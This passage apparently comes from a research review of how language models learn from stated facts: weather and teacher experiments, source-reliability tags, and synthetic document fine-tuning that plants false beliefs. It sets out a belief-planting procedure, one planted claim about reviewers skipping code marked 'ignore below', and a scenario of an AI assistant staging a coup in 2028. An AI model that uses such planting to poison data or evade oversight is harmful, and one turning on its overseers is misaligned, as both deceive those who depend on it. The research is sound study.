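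A looser kind of matching could explain the results of all four tests. The model could learn that places like Italy go with words like "women", and this association could spread to related places, related words and women's names. Each test changed the place names or the way gender appears, but not both, so at least one direct link always remained. For its predictions to move in the stated direction, the model would still need some sensitivity to negation, or the phrasings would have to be imbalanced.

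The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn both a strong association and a weak version of the fact. After training on plain statements of the invented facts, LLaMA 3 8B, a later Meta model, answered direct questions about them perfectly. But it answered only 58% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and 39% of questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. They also trained the model on texts that linked the same names indirectly. For example, one passage gives each of several cities a colour and then gives the colour of a country's capital, without naming the capital next to the country. After this training, the model scored 99% on the multiple-choice questions and 93% on the two-fact questions.

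The teacher descriptions are also mostly plain statements, although they have 200 phrasings instead of ten and many are negative. A mixture of word association and inference from the descriptions would fit Llama-2 7B's results, since its predictions shift a lot when the prompt names the country and much less when it names the capital. To separate the two, an experimenter could write descriptions that name only cities and avoid "male" and "female", then test the models on countries using profiles that start with a name. Word association would have to spread much further in that test, while the inference would be no harder than in the test with city names alone.

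## Weather reports: stated sunny and rainy months

The third experiment replaces countries with the months of the year. Months come in a fixed order, so the training examples can follow a trend that a model could extend to months without examples. Of the three tasks, this is also the closest to the one that introduced the problem, in which a model writes weather reports for London in 2050. Meinke and Evans ran the experiment only on davinci, the largest GPT-3 model.

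### Predictions without descriptions

The researchers made 300 demonstrations by repeatedly picking a month at random and then drawing either sunny or rainy weather for it. The chance of rain rose in equal steps from 20% in January to 80% in December. GPT-4 wrote each report, which began with "Sunny" or "Rainy" and then gave a temperature, a humidity and a one-sentence description. Each month had about 25 reports, enough for a model to learn a rough rate of rain for that month. The researchers then left November and December out of the training data.

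A model trained on these reports roughly matched the rising chance of rain from January to October. Its predictions for November and December lay on a straight line from October's rate back down to January's. With the intended rates of 69% for October and 20% for January, that line passes through 53% in November and 36% in December. Continuing the upward trend would have given about 75% and 80%. Meinke and Evans saw the same behaviour in all their runs, including those in which the year got sunnier.

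This is a sensible guess, since January follows December, and it fits earlier findings about language models' internal representations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that representations of the months form a circle, while those of historical years form an open curve. They attribute the circle to how often two months appear together in text, which depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations even in GPT-2, davinci's predecessor, although GPT-2 couldn't do calendar arithmetic. If davinci's representations are similar, November and December lie between October and January, and one would expect predictions for them to fall between those two months' rates.

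As a result, the descriptions in this experiment conflict with the demonstrations less than the design suggests. A statement that November was sunny would conflict with a 75% chance of rain, but it hardly conflicts with a 53% chance.

### The effect of the descriptions

Each run includes 200 descriptions of November and 200 of December, in which one month is sunny and the other rainy. Half affirm the stated weather ("Almost all days in November were sunny") and half deny the opposite ("Almost no days in November were rainy"). Both examples come from the researchers' instructions to GPT-4, and both name the month before the weather. If most of the phrasings do the same, the even split between affirmations and denials guards against word matching better than it did in the teacher experiment, where the negative example put the country last. But the researchers did not repeat their other checks,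 such as changing the key words, on the weather reports.

They trained models in groups of four, reversing the yearly trend in half of them and swapping which month was sunny. Five groups gave 20 runs and, with two months per run, 40 data points. The average direction-adjusted effect (DAE) was 0.34 ± 0.17 nats. The measure is cleaner here than for the medical questions because "Sun" and "Rain" had nearly all the probability and "Sun" was almost always the start of "Sunny".

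Meinke and Evans translate the average as a move from a 20% to a 26% chance of rain. The arithmetic is right, but the model's predictions for the left-out months started closer to 50%, so they changed by somewhat more. November would go from the interpolated 53% to 61% if the descriptions called it rainy and to 44% if they called it sunny. December would go from 36% to 45% if called rainy and to 29% if called sunny.

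The 0.34-nat shift is still only about 15% of the average 2.2 nats needed to follow the descriptions fully. That average was also 2.2 nats in the teacher experiment, where the same model shifted by about 24% of it.

The confidence interval assumes that the 40 data points are independent, which Meinke and Evans admit is not strictly justified. Two points come from each model, and the four conditions in a group are fixed by design instead of drawn at random. The pairing could make the true uncertainty larger or smaller. If some models learn all their descriptions better than others, the DAEs for the two months will tend to rise and fall together, and the 40 points will contain less information than 40 independent points would. If a model drifts towards "Rain" for both months, one DAE goes up and the other goes down, so the drift cancels out within the pair.

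In the worst case, both months in a run always give the same result, which leaves only 20 independent data points and widens the interval to about ±0.24. That interval would still exclude zero, so the conclusion that the descriptions had some effect would hold. A more serious limitation is that all 20 runs used November and December, so the interval doesn't cover how the result might differ for other months, such as April and May.

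### Rain in alternate months

In a variant of the experiment, the chance of rain alternated between 20% and 80% from one month to the next. The models learned the rates for the months they saw but did not continue the pattern into November and December.

The circle of months may explain why. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the strongest components of the representations change slowly around the circle, and those that change quickly are weak. A pattern that flips every month changes as quickly as possible. A model could still memorize it for ten months, but it would have little basis for predicting the other two unless it used the months' numbers, for example that November is month 11 and therefore odd.

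The descriptions still shifted the predictions, by 0.33 ± 0.24 nats over 20 runs. This nearly equals the effect under the steady trend, but the evidence is weaker. If this interval also treats two months per run as independent, the worst case above would widen it to about ±0.34, just enough to include zero.

### Rain in alternate years

Meinke and Evans thought odd and even might be more natural for numbers than for months, so they tried the same alternation with years. This time the models extended the pattern to years outside the training range.

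Language models seem to represent whether a number is odd or even in an easily usable form. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell odd numbers from even ones using only a model's representations of the numbers. The classifier for the smallest GPT-2 scored 99.4 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and it did equally well on longer numbers that GPT-2 reads in two or three pieces. The researchers did not test davinci, but a model with similar representations could learn "even years are sunny" as a single rule and apply it to any year.

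The extension broke down around 2020 unless the years in the training data ended earlier. Meinke and Evans suspect this is because davinci's pretraining data ended around then. The way years are tokenized could also contribute. According to *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), the GPT-2 tokenizer, which GPT-3 apparently shares, has a separate token for each year from 1930 to 2020 and splits later years into pieces.

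Descriptions of individual years had no measurable effect. The average effect was −0.01 ± 0.22 nats with unrealized descriptions and 0.00 ± 0.20 nats when the training data also contained realized ones. Both figures come from only four runs, and they are probably not independent, since both use models trained on the demonstrations alone as the baseline.

### Is the effect consistent?

In their abstract, Meinke and Evans say the effect of descriptions is consistent across three domains. In an earlier workshop version, which covers only the weather and teacher experiments, they call it "clear and systematic". Both claims are fair for the main result in each domain, but they don't mention the years in either abstract.

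The interval for years, −0.23 to 0.21 nats, excludes the average of 0.34 found for months under the steady trend. But the interval for months goes down to 0.17, so the two overlap slightly, and a true effect of about 0.2 nats would be compatible with both. The two averages differ by 0.35 ± 0.28 nats, which, taken at face value, suggests that the descriptions had less effect for years. The comparison with alternating months is closer in design but less clear, with a difference of 0.34 ± 0.33 nats.

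Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because four runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary, and the method the researchers describe for the months doesn't correct for this. If they also used that method for the years and counted each run as one data point, a t-test would widen the interval from ±0.22 to about ±0.36, which would just include 0.34.

Four runs can easily miss an effect of this size. When Meinke and Evans repeated the teacher experiment on davinci-002, OpenAI's replacement for davinci, four runs gave 0.46 ± 0.39 nats with unrealized descriptions and 0.35 ± 0.40 with realized ones added. The second average is as large as the effect for months but isn't statistically significant. The runs with years varied less, so they are better evidence against a large effect than the davinci-002 runs would have been, but they are still weak evidence against a small one.

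It therefore seems safest to limit the claim of consistency to body parts, countries and months. This restriction is awkward because the scenarios that motivate the paper depend on years. One is the London forecast for 2050. The other is whether a hypothetical AI assistant would stay harmless in 2028 if its pretraining data included documents predicting that AI systems will stage a coup that year, and its fine-tuning data showed only harmless conversations dated up to 2023. Only the experiment with years used descriptions about such dates, and it showed no effect.

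### Why descriptions of years might fail

Perhaps the alternating pattern was too strong. It gave a definite prediction for every year, while for November and December the models could only roughly interpolate between October and January. But davinci also extended the regional pattern in the teacher experiment, and the descriptions still had an effect there.

The table groups davinci's results with unrealized descriptions by whether the model extended the pattern in the demonstrations and whether the descriptions were about names or numbers.

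| | Names (countries or months) | Numbers (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Model extended the pattern | Teachers: 0.52 | Alternating years: −0.01 |
| Model did not extend the pattern | Steady trend in months: 0.34; alternating months: 0.33 | Not tested |

The effect disappears in the column for numbers but not in the row for extended patterns, which gives some reason to suspect that the numbers are responsible. The comparison is imperfect because the teacher experiment is a different task. Two of the six countries it described were in Asia, where there was no pattern to extend, and the rule that odd years are rainy may influence a model's predictions more strongly than a rule about continents.

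Facts about individual numbers might be hard for a model to learn. To learn that 1987 was sunny, a model has to change its prediction for 1987 without changing it much for 1986 or 1988. If neighbouring years have very similar representations, as the smooth curve that Karkada and colleagues describe would suggest, much of what the model learns about one year will also affect its predictions for the next. Descriptions that call one year sunny and a nearby one rainy would then partly cancel out. The same could happen with November and December, but there are only 12 months, so neighbouring months are probably easier to tell apart. The odd-even rule avoids this difficulty because hundreds of examples all teach the same distinction, and none requires the model to single out one year.

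*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) offers some indirect support. In about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, numerical facts were significantly harder to teach than categorical ones. For those numerical facts, however, the model had to remember the number itself, such as the length of the hiking trails in a national park. In the weather descriptions, the number only identifies the year, and the model has to remember "sunny" or "rainy". A model could be bad at recalling quantities and still easily learn whether 1987 was labelled sunny or rainy.

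The existing results can't separate the effect of an overly strong pattern from that of a problem with numbers, because the switch from months to years changed both at once. They also can't rule out a small effect that four runs missed. With 20 runs and the same variation, the interval would shrink to about ±0.10, narrow enough to detect an effect half the size of the one for months. An experimenter could isolate the role of numbers by giving each year in the demonstrations a randomly chosen chance of rain, which would leave no pattern to extend. This would fill the empty cell in the table. It would also help to ask the models directly what the weather was like in a described year. If they couldn't answer, they probably hadn't linked the fact to the year; otherwise, the failure must lie in applying it to the reports.

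Nobody outside OpenAI can run these tests on the original model. OpenAI told developers in *GPT-4 API general availability* that they would have to replace models fine-tuned on the old GPT-3 versions by January 4, 2024. It ended new fine-tuning of davinci-002 on October 28, 2024, according to a notice quoted in *Davinci-002 is not available for fine-tuning or does not exist*, a thread on its developer forum. Llama-2 7B would be a good substitute. Its weights are public, and it showed a much larger effect than davinci in the teacher experiment, so a null result in a test using years would be harder to attribute to a generally weak response to descriptions.

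## Invented names: definitions from reliable and unreliable sources

Meinke and Evans gave no source for their descriptions, so a model had no reason to trust one more than another. Their descriptions also never contradicted a demonstration about the same item. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied both the source and the agreement with demonstrations. They tagged each statement, made one tag reliable and another unreliable, and tested whether a model relied more on new statements with the reliable tag. They compare this to learning that Wikipedia is more useful than the message board 4chan for predicting other text. The paper's first version was *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (2023).

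### Two stages of training

The researchers took 4,000 famous people, half of them women, and replaced most of their names with aliases, random strings of characters. Each definition consists of a tag, an alias and a name. The tags are also random strings, so the model can't have learned anything about them in pretraining. Here they are called tag A (reliable) and tag B (unreliable).

Suppose the first-stage data contain the definition "A xyz Cleopatra". Separate training examples are question-answer pairs in which xyz was a queen who lived in Egypt and was born in the 1st century BC. A model that knows who Cleopatra was can use the definition to predict these answers. Tag B appears only on definitions that clash with the answers. For example, "B abc Socrates" goes with answers in which abc was a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century. The definitions are descriptions and the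 question-answer pairs are demonstrations, so xyz has a realized description, while the demonstrations for abc contradict its description.

The second stage has new aliases with definitions but no questions, such as "A bgn Darwin" and "B qwe Curie". The researchers ask the model what bgn and qwe did. Without a definition, "King" is a good guess because the data include many royals, so the answer "Scientist" suggests that the model used the definition. The scoring treats every second-stage definition as true, whichever tag it has, so the two kinds of definition differ only in what the model learned about their tags in the first stage.

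| Group | People | Definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, agreeing | 1,000 | Tag A | Yes |
| First stage, clashing | 1,000 | Tag B | Yes |
| First stage, no definition | 400 | None | Yes |
| First stage, real names kept | 400 | None | Yes |
| Second stage, reliable tag | 320 | Tag A | No |
| Second stage, unreliable tag | 320 | Tag B | No |
| Second stage, new tag | 320 | A tag absent from the first stage | No |
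| Never in training | 240 | None | No |

The main model was Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. Training made 20 passes over the first-stage data and 10 over the second-stage data. Each definition had one fixed wording, whereas Meinke and Evans wrote about 200 phrasings of each fact.

Each person had six questions, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. For people in the first stage, five questions went into training and the sixth was the test. For the others, all six were test questions. The researchers scored answers by exact match, the share of questions for which the model's answer matches an accepted one. They ran the main experiment 20 times with new aliases, tags and groups.

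### How much the definitions mattered

After the first stage, the model answered more test questions correctly about aliases with agreeing definitions than about aliases with none. Clashing definitions lowered accuracy slightly. After the second stage, it answered more questions correctly about people defined with tag A than about those defined with tag B. Krasheninnikov and colleagues plot the accuracies instead of listing them, and call the differences in learning "small but significant". The 95% confidence intervals are mostly too narrow to see on the charts, so there is little doubt that the differences are real. The measured effect is a modest difference in averages, although the example of bgn and qwe makes it look all-or-nothing.

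The definitions could improve accuracy only a little in the first stage. The model had already seen five answers about each alias, which helped it answer the sixth question. Its accuracy for aliases without definitions was not far below its accuracy for people who kept their real names. That difference is roughly the most a definition could add, because a model that had fully connected xyz with Cleopatra should do about as well as one that sees Cleopatra's name.

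In a simpler experiment, each alias stood for a number. When the researchers added more training questions per alias, accuracy reached 99% and agreeing definitions stopped making a difference. A description can therefore have little effect when the demonstrations already supply the answer. This can't explain the small shifts that Meinke and Evans found, because their left-out items had no demonstrations.

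The harm from clashing definitions is more surprising, because using those definitions made the training answers harder to predict. The researchers suggest that the model simply associated the alias with the name next to it. The same kind of word matching could explain part of the teacher results.

The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition almost equally well during training, so the difference between the tags in the second stage doesn't come from learning one set of sentences better than the other. For example, the model learned that "Curie" follows "B qwe" about as well as it learned that "Darwin" follows "A bgn", but it used the Darwin definition more when answering questions. A model can therefore store a statement and still make little use of it, which is one of the two possible explanations for the weak effect of the medical rules.

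The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and here it is implicit because they used ordinary training instead of an algorithm designed for it. The first stage changed how much later training on a new statement shifted the model's answers. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, since the data contained no questions.

The model may have learned that tag A means "is" and tag B means "isn't", in which case it would be right not to treat qwe as Curie. In a blog post about the paper, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov objects that this doesn't explain why the tags' meanings would change what the model learns from training on a new definition, as opposed to how it reads one in a prompt. When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt, the model relied on those with tag A and ignored those with tag B, as expected.

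### A tag with no history

The researchers also asked directly which person an invented name referred to, with questions such as "What is the name of bgn?" Accuracy was lower than on the ordinary questions, but the difference between tags A and B was much larger.

However, the model did better on this test with definitions that had a completely new tag than with definitions that had tag A. If the first stage had trained it to rely on tag A, one would expect the opposite. The researchers say they are unsure why this happened. Maybe the model uses definitions by default, and the first stage mainly trained it to ignore those with tag B. That would explain why tag A had no advantage over a new tag, but not why it did worse.

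The result changed when the researchers combined both stages into one training run. Tag A then did better than the new tag.

Meinke and Evans included realized descriptions in their experiments to make models rely more on unrealized ones. They trained on everything together, so the combined run is the closer parallel, and it suggests that realized descriptions should help. But adding them made little difference in the medical and teacher experiments, possibly because all of the realized descriptions were true. A model trained without unreliable statements benefits less from learning which statements to use.

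### What makes the difference larger or smaller

In the main experiment, the tags predicted perfectly whether a definition would agree with the answers. The researchers also tried less reliable tags, so that tag A was right, and tag B wrong, only some of the time. When both rates were 50%, the tags carried no information, and the model treated them the same. The difference in how the model treated them grew as the tags became more reliable.

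At 95%, the tag mattered more than whether the definition was true. When asked "Who is xyz?", the model gave the name in the definition more often if the definition had tag A and clashed with the training answers than if it had tag B and agreed with them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the model relied more on the definitions than on the training answers. But the training answers never include a person's name, so only the definitions answered this question directly. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a trusted statement can override demonstrations than if the model had changed its answer to a question such as where xyz lived.

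Word order in a definition also has a large effect. The researchers tried all six orders of tag, alias and name. When the name came before the alias, as in "A Cleopatra xyz", the model did very badly at naming the person, and the tag made no difference. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

When the order was alias, name, tag, the tag had no significant effect on the naming questions and a weaker but still highly significant effect on the ordinary questions (p = 0.00000005). This is roughly what one would expect from a model that reads from left to right, because it predicts the name before it reaches the tag.

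Word order may have weakened some of Meinke and Evans's descriptions too, because the test prompts give the country first and ask for the gender. If the reversal curse applies, sentences that name the country last would contribute less than those that start with it, so fewer than 200 of the 200 phrasings would be fully effective.

The third factor is batch size, the number of training examples the model processes before each change to its weights. The researchers varied it with Pythia-1B, combining both stages into one run. The effect of the tags weakened as batches grew and practically disappeared when each batch contained the whole dataset. The trend may reverse for small batches of around 32 examples, but this is uncertain because there were only five runs per batch size. The effect of batch size makes studies harder to compare, because two experimenters using the same model and the same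 sentences could get different results just by choosing different batch sizes.

The effect also appeared in Llama-2 7B, which Meinke and Evans used, and in an image-recognition task. It was smaller for ordinary questions about books, films and other creative works. Among the Pythia models, it became noticeable at about 1 billion weights.

### Accuracy and log odds

Exact-match accuracy can't be converted into the shifts in log odds that Meinke and Evans report. Suppose "Scientist" and "King" are the only likely answers to a question about bgn, and the model gives whichever is more probable. A definition that raises the log odds of "Scientist" by 0.58 nats might raise its probability from 20% to 31%. The model still answers "King", so the score doesn't change. If the probability starts at 45%, the same shift raises it to 59%, and the model switches to "Scientist", the correct answer.

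The change in accuracy therefore depends on how many answers were already close to switching between right and wrong. A small difference between tags could mean that every prediction changed a little, or that a few changed a lot and the rest didn't change. Guessing also affects the score. Half of the people are men, so a model that answered "male" to every question about gender and got everything else wrong would still score about 8% overall.

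Exact match checks the whole answer, not just its first word. When Pythia names Darwin, the definition almost certainly affected its answer. But "small" refers to different quantities in the two studies, and neither result shows which model responded more strongly to its statements.

### Reliability in more realistic text

Random tags that perfectly predict the truth are much clearer signals than most real documents contain. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more natural signals. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of generated documents that treated a false claim as true, and varied the people and institutions named in them. One version used well-known, credible names, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations and signs of credibility. The model accepted the claim to about the same degree in each version. Replacing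 technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

This doesn't contradict the alias experiments, because the difference between tags A and B depends on a source the model had learned to distrust, and none of the versions attributed the claim to such a source. The closest comparison in the alias experiments is between tag A and the new tag, where a good record didn't reliably help. Both studies would fit a model that uses most statements by default and discounts a source only after clear evidence against it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by adding a discredited publisher to realistic documents.

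*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the alias results as a form of abduction, or inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence. On this view, the model infers from the training answers which source is reliable. Models also retain information about when they learned something. In Krasheninnikov's doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), simple classifiers could tell from a model's internal activations, with about 90% accuracy, whether it had learned about an alias early or late in fine-tuning. A model could in principle use this information to favour newer statements over older ones, but the result doesn't show that it does.

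Models differ in how much they respond to a source's reliability, even when the prompt states it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and told them how often its source was right. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Google's Gemma followed the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, and GPT-5.4's changed relatively little.

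*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compared such shifts with the change in log odds given by Bayes' rule. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time provides no information, and any answer suggested by a source that is never right must be wrong. Gemma's and Qwen's predictions still moved substantially towards the suggested answer in both cases.

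## False facts taught through thousands of documents

Meinke and Evans gave their models about 200 sentences on each country or month. Other researchers have since trained models on millions of words about a single false claim, with much larger effects. For example, a model trained this way can recommend baking cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F, and use the higher temperature when estimating a bakery's costs.

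*Synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF) means training a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) mentions two uses in safety research: teaching a model about exploits in its training tasks, and giving it background knowledge about its own training.

### From a claim to a trained model

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the procedure they used at the AI company Anthropic. For the claim about cakes, it goes as follows:

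1. The researchers start from a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. Here, professional bakers recommend 450°F, frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
2. They reduce this description to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of documents that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles. It then plans specific documents of each kind and writes them.
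4. The language model criticizes and rewrites each document, removing contradictions and leftovers such as "[Name Here]".
5. The researchers fine-tune another model on the documents as if they were extra pretraining text, and then question it in an ordinary chat.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting in step 4 made a drastic difference. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so those drafts sometimes contradicted it. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly. Realism seems to matter less than consistency. Slocum and colleagues tried different ways of improving a set of poor documents. Making them agree with the universe context and state the claim more directly helped a lot, and much more than making them look more realistic.

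SDF also makes models bring up the planted topic in answers to loosely related questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a special marker. The model isn't trained to predict the marker, but it learns to write about the topic mainly when the marker is present. For each claim, their standard run used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, which cost about $80 to generate.

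### How plausibility and the amount of text matter

Wang and colleagues tested 12 false claims. Four changed events that happened after the model's training data ended, such as turning a fatal plane crash into a safe landing. Four changed earlier events, such as saying a judge upheld Elon Musk's Tesla pay package when the judge had struck it down. The other four were "egregiously false" claims, including the one about cakes and an inverse-cube law of gravity. The main model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they repeated the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1.

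They say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with it in a wide range of contexts. Their four tests were:

- a factual question with four options, one of which fits the planted claim
- a question with two options, one true and one planted
- an open question, with another language model judging whether the answer fits the truth or the claim
- a comparison in which the model reads full descriptions of both versions and reasons about which is more likely

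The models accepted most of the false claims but not the least plausible ones. On the strictest test, which showed a model the true and false versions together, scores fell steadily from the most plausible class of claims to the least. A model could also accept a claim on one test and reject it on another. After training on documents about inverse-cube gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but recognized it as false when it saw both versions.

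In every model Wang and colleagues tested, scores rose as the number of documents increased from roughly 10,000 to 80,000. Llama's scores also rose with more passes through the same documents. Slocum and colleagues tested smaller numbers and found that answers typically began to favour the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, scores on direct questions were high for the more plausible claims, while scores for the egregious ones kept rising with more text.

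The number of documents matters partly because more documents mean more training steps. When Slocum and colleagues held the number of steps fixed, they could use far fewer distinct documents for plausible claims without lowering the scores. This didn't work for egregious claims, such as that programmers reviewing code skip any section marked with an "ignore below" comment. Answers to open questions favoured that claim 80% of the time after training on 40,000 distinct documents, but only 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000.

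### Twenty-four claims and three methods

Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, using 24 claims in four classes.

| Class | Number of claims | Example of a planted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes should bake at 450°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the training data ended | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
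| Event after the training data ended | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation) for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which finds the layer of the model that stores an association, such as the one between baking a cake and 350°F, and changes that layer's weights so that the model associates baking a cake with 450°F instead.

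AlphaEdit works on short associations, so the researchers had to split each universe context into single-sentence edits. They found it hard to make the edits short enough without losing the connections between them. AlphaEdit therefore did poorly partly because it is badly suited to claims that come with a whole story.

### Fermi estimates

A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation that multiplies several guesses. For the cake claim, one question is about the maintenance budget of bakeries. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run, so the claim should affect the answer even though the question doesn't mention baking temperatures. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the planted claim or the truth better, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. The score is the fraction of the remaining responses that fitted the planted claim better.

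Slocum and colleagues present these scores in a bar chart and give no percentages in the text. Both SDF and prompting led models to use the claims in their estimates, while weight editing largely failed. In one case, the false law of gravity affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. The scores for events after the training data ended are harder to interpret. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the false versions seemed more likely and even the untrained model often favoured them.

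The score doesn't measure how far an estimate moved. In one published example, the planted claim is that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, and the task is to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of certain graduate programmes in finance and psychology. The SDF model cited the claim and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the edited model, which didn't use the claim. A judge could count both the SDF and prompted responses as following the claim, although only the $66 million estimate is unusual. The example can't show how much the claim changed the estimate, because it has only one answer per model and the other guesses in each calculation also differ.

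### Challenges to the planted claim

A model that repeats a claim may only be playing along. When Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on open questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. They therefore challenged the models in several ways:

- **A warning:** The researchers told the model that its fine-tuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the SDF models' scores only slightly, but the prompted models' scores dropped substantially.
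- **Criticism:** The model had to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. SDF models usually failed to spot the planted falsehood, except for the least plausible claims.
- **Debate:** Claude argued against the claim for four turns. SDF models mostly kept to it and often argued back with details from the universe context, while prompted models often gave it up.
- **Longer reasoning:** Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, used up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning on six of the claims. This made almost no difference, and the model changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

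Evidence in the prompt had a stronger effect. When a simulated web search returned the full true account, the SDF models' answers matched the planted claim much less often. But a search that returned the false account also shifted the answers of the model without SDF training toward that account. The drop therefore mostly reflects how readily models follow authoritative text in the prompt, and doesn't show that the planted claims were especially weak.

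### Probes of the model's internal activations

Slocum and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using only a model's internal activations. They trained the first probes on ordinary facts and applied them to the planted claims. After either SDF or prompting, the probes mostly classified the planted claims as true and the corresponding real facts as false, except for the most egregious claims. But prompted models readily abandoned the same claims when challenged, so this result is weak evidence that a claim has replaced the fact a model had learned.

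In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 facts they had not planted, then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics at a time and tested it on the one left out. The probe recognized most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

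A successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the planted false claims, because the probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' style. Those documents used words for surprise more often than normal web pages do. Including planted true claims controls for some such differences, but perhaps not all.

### Why basic knowledge resists

The egregious claims did worst on nearly every test. Slocum and colleagues could predict much of this from the model's answers to two-option questions before fine-tuning. The probability it gave to the false option explained nearly 60% of the variation in most of the later scores.

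The starting point could have this effect even if training shifted every claim by the same amount in log odds. If that shift were 4 nats, a claim that started at 20% would end at 93%, while one that started at 0.1% would reach only 5%. A test that records only whether the model favors each claim would count the first as a success and the second as a failure. Real training probably doesn't shift every claim equally, so this can only be part of the explanation.

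### Stating the claim in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They generated 200 to 500 documents for each of about 10,000 false claims, put the matching claim in the tag before each document, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the documents. They then tested the model on claims it had not seen in training.

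The "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Part of this rise comes from the trained models naming the source less often. The original model sometimes followed the claims too, but it almost always said where they came from, and such responses don't count toward the rate.

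The claim is in the prompt, so using it isn't out-of-context reasoning. But the training resembles adding realized descriptions, because each stated claim helps the model predict the text paired with it. Realized descriptions made little difference in Meinke and Evans's experiments, whereas training on thousands of these pairs made the model rely more on new statements, at least when they were in the prompt.

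When a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model was more likely to abandon a claim than a model trained by ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning on 10,000 documents about that claim alone. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and belief rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

### Why the large effects are compatible with the small ones

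The table compares Meinke and Evans's teacher experiment with the standard SDF run. The token count for the teacher experiment is an estimate based on 12 or 13 tokens per sentence.

| | Teacher profiles | SDF on the cake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Text per claim | 200 sentences, about 2,500 tokens | 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens |
| Content | One assertion in many wordings | The claim with reasons, details and consequences |
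| Opposing demonstrations in the fine-tuning data | Yes, for two of the six countries | None added |
| Measure | Change in the log odds of the next word | Share of clear answers that favour the claim |

The SDF run has about 8,000 times as much text as the sentences about Italy. Even 2,000 documents, around the point where answers begin to favour a claim, contain about 400 times as much. If Meinke and Evans had judged whole answers as for or against the claim, they might have seen almost no effect from so little text.

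The content of the text could also matter. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of the universe context instead of varied documents, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse when it had to apply the claim elsewhere. Meinke and Evans used only paraphrases. Some documents may also serve as both descriptions and demonstrations, since a recipe that sets the oven to 450°F is an example of what a model should write when someone asks for a recipe.

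In SDF, the false fact conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, where many recipes used 350°F. In Meinke and Evans's experiments, the stated facts also conflicted with demonstrations in the same fine-tuning run, which had the same format as the test. The closest SDF equivalent would be to mix the documents about cakes with chats in which an assistant recommends 350°F for other baked goods, and then ask the model about cakes.

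The choice of measure also affects how large a result looks. A judge reading 100 answers would hardly notice a rise from 1% to 1.8%, the average effect on medical questions. Leaving out unclear answers can make a score look more decisive. If 45 answers favour the claim, 15 oppose it and 40 are unclear, the score without the unclear answers is 75%.

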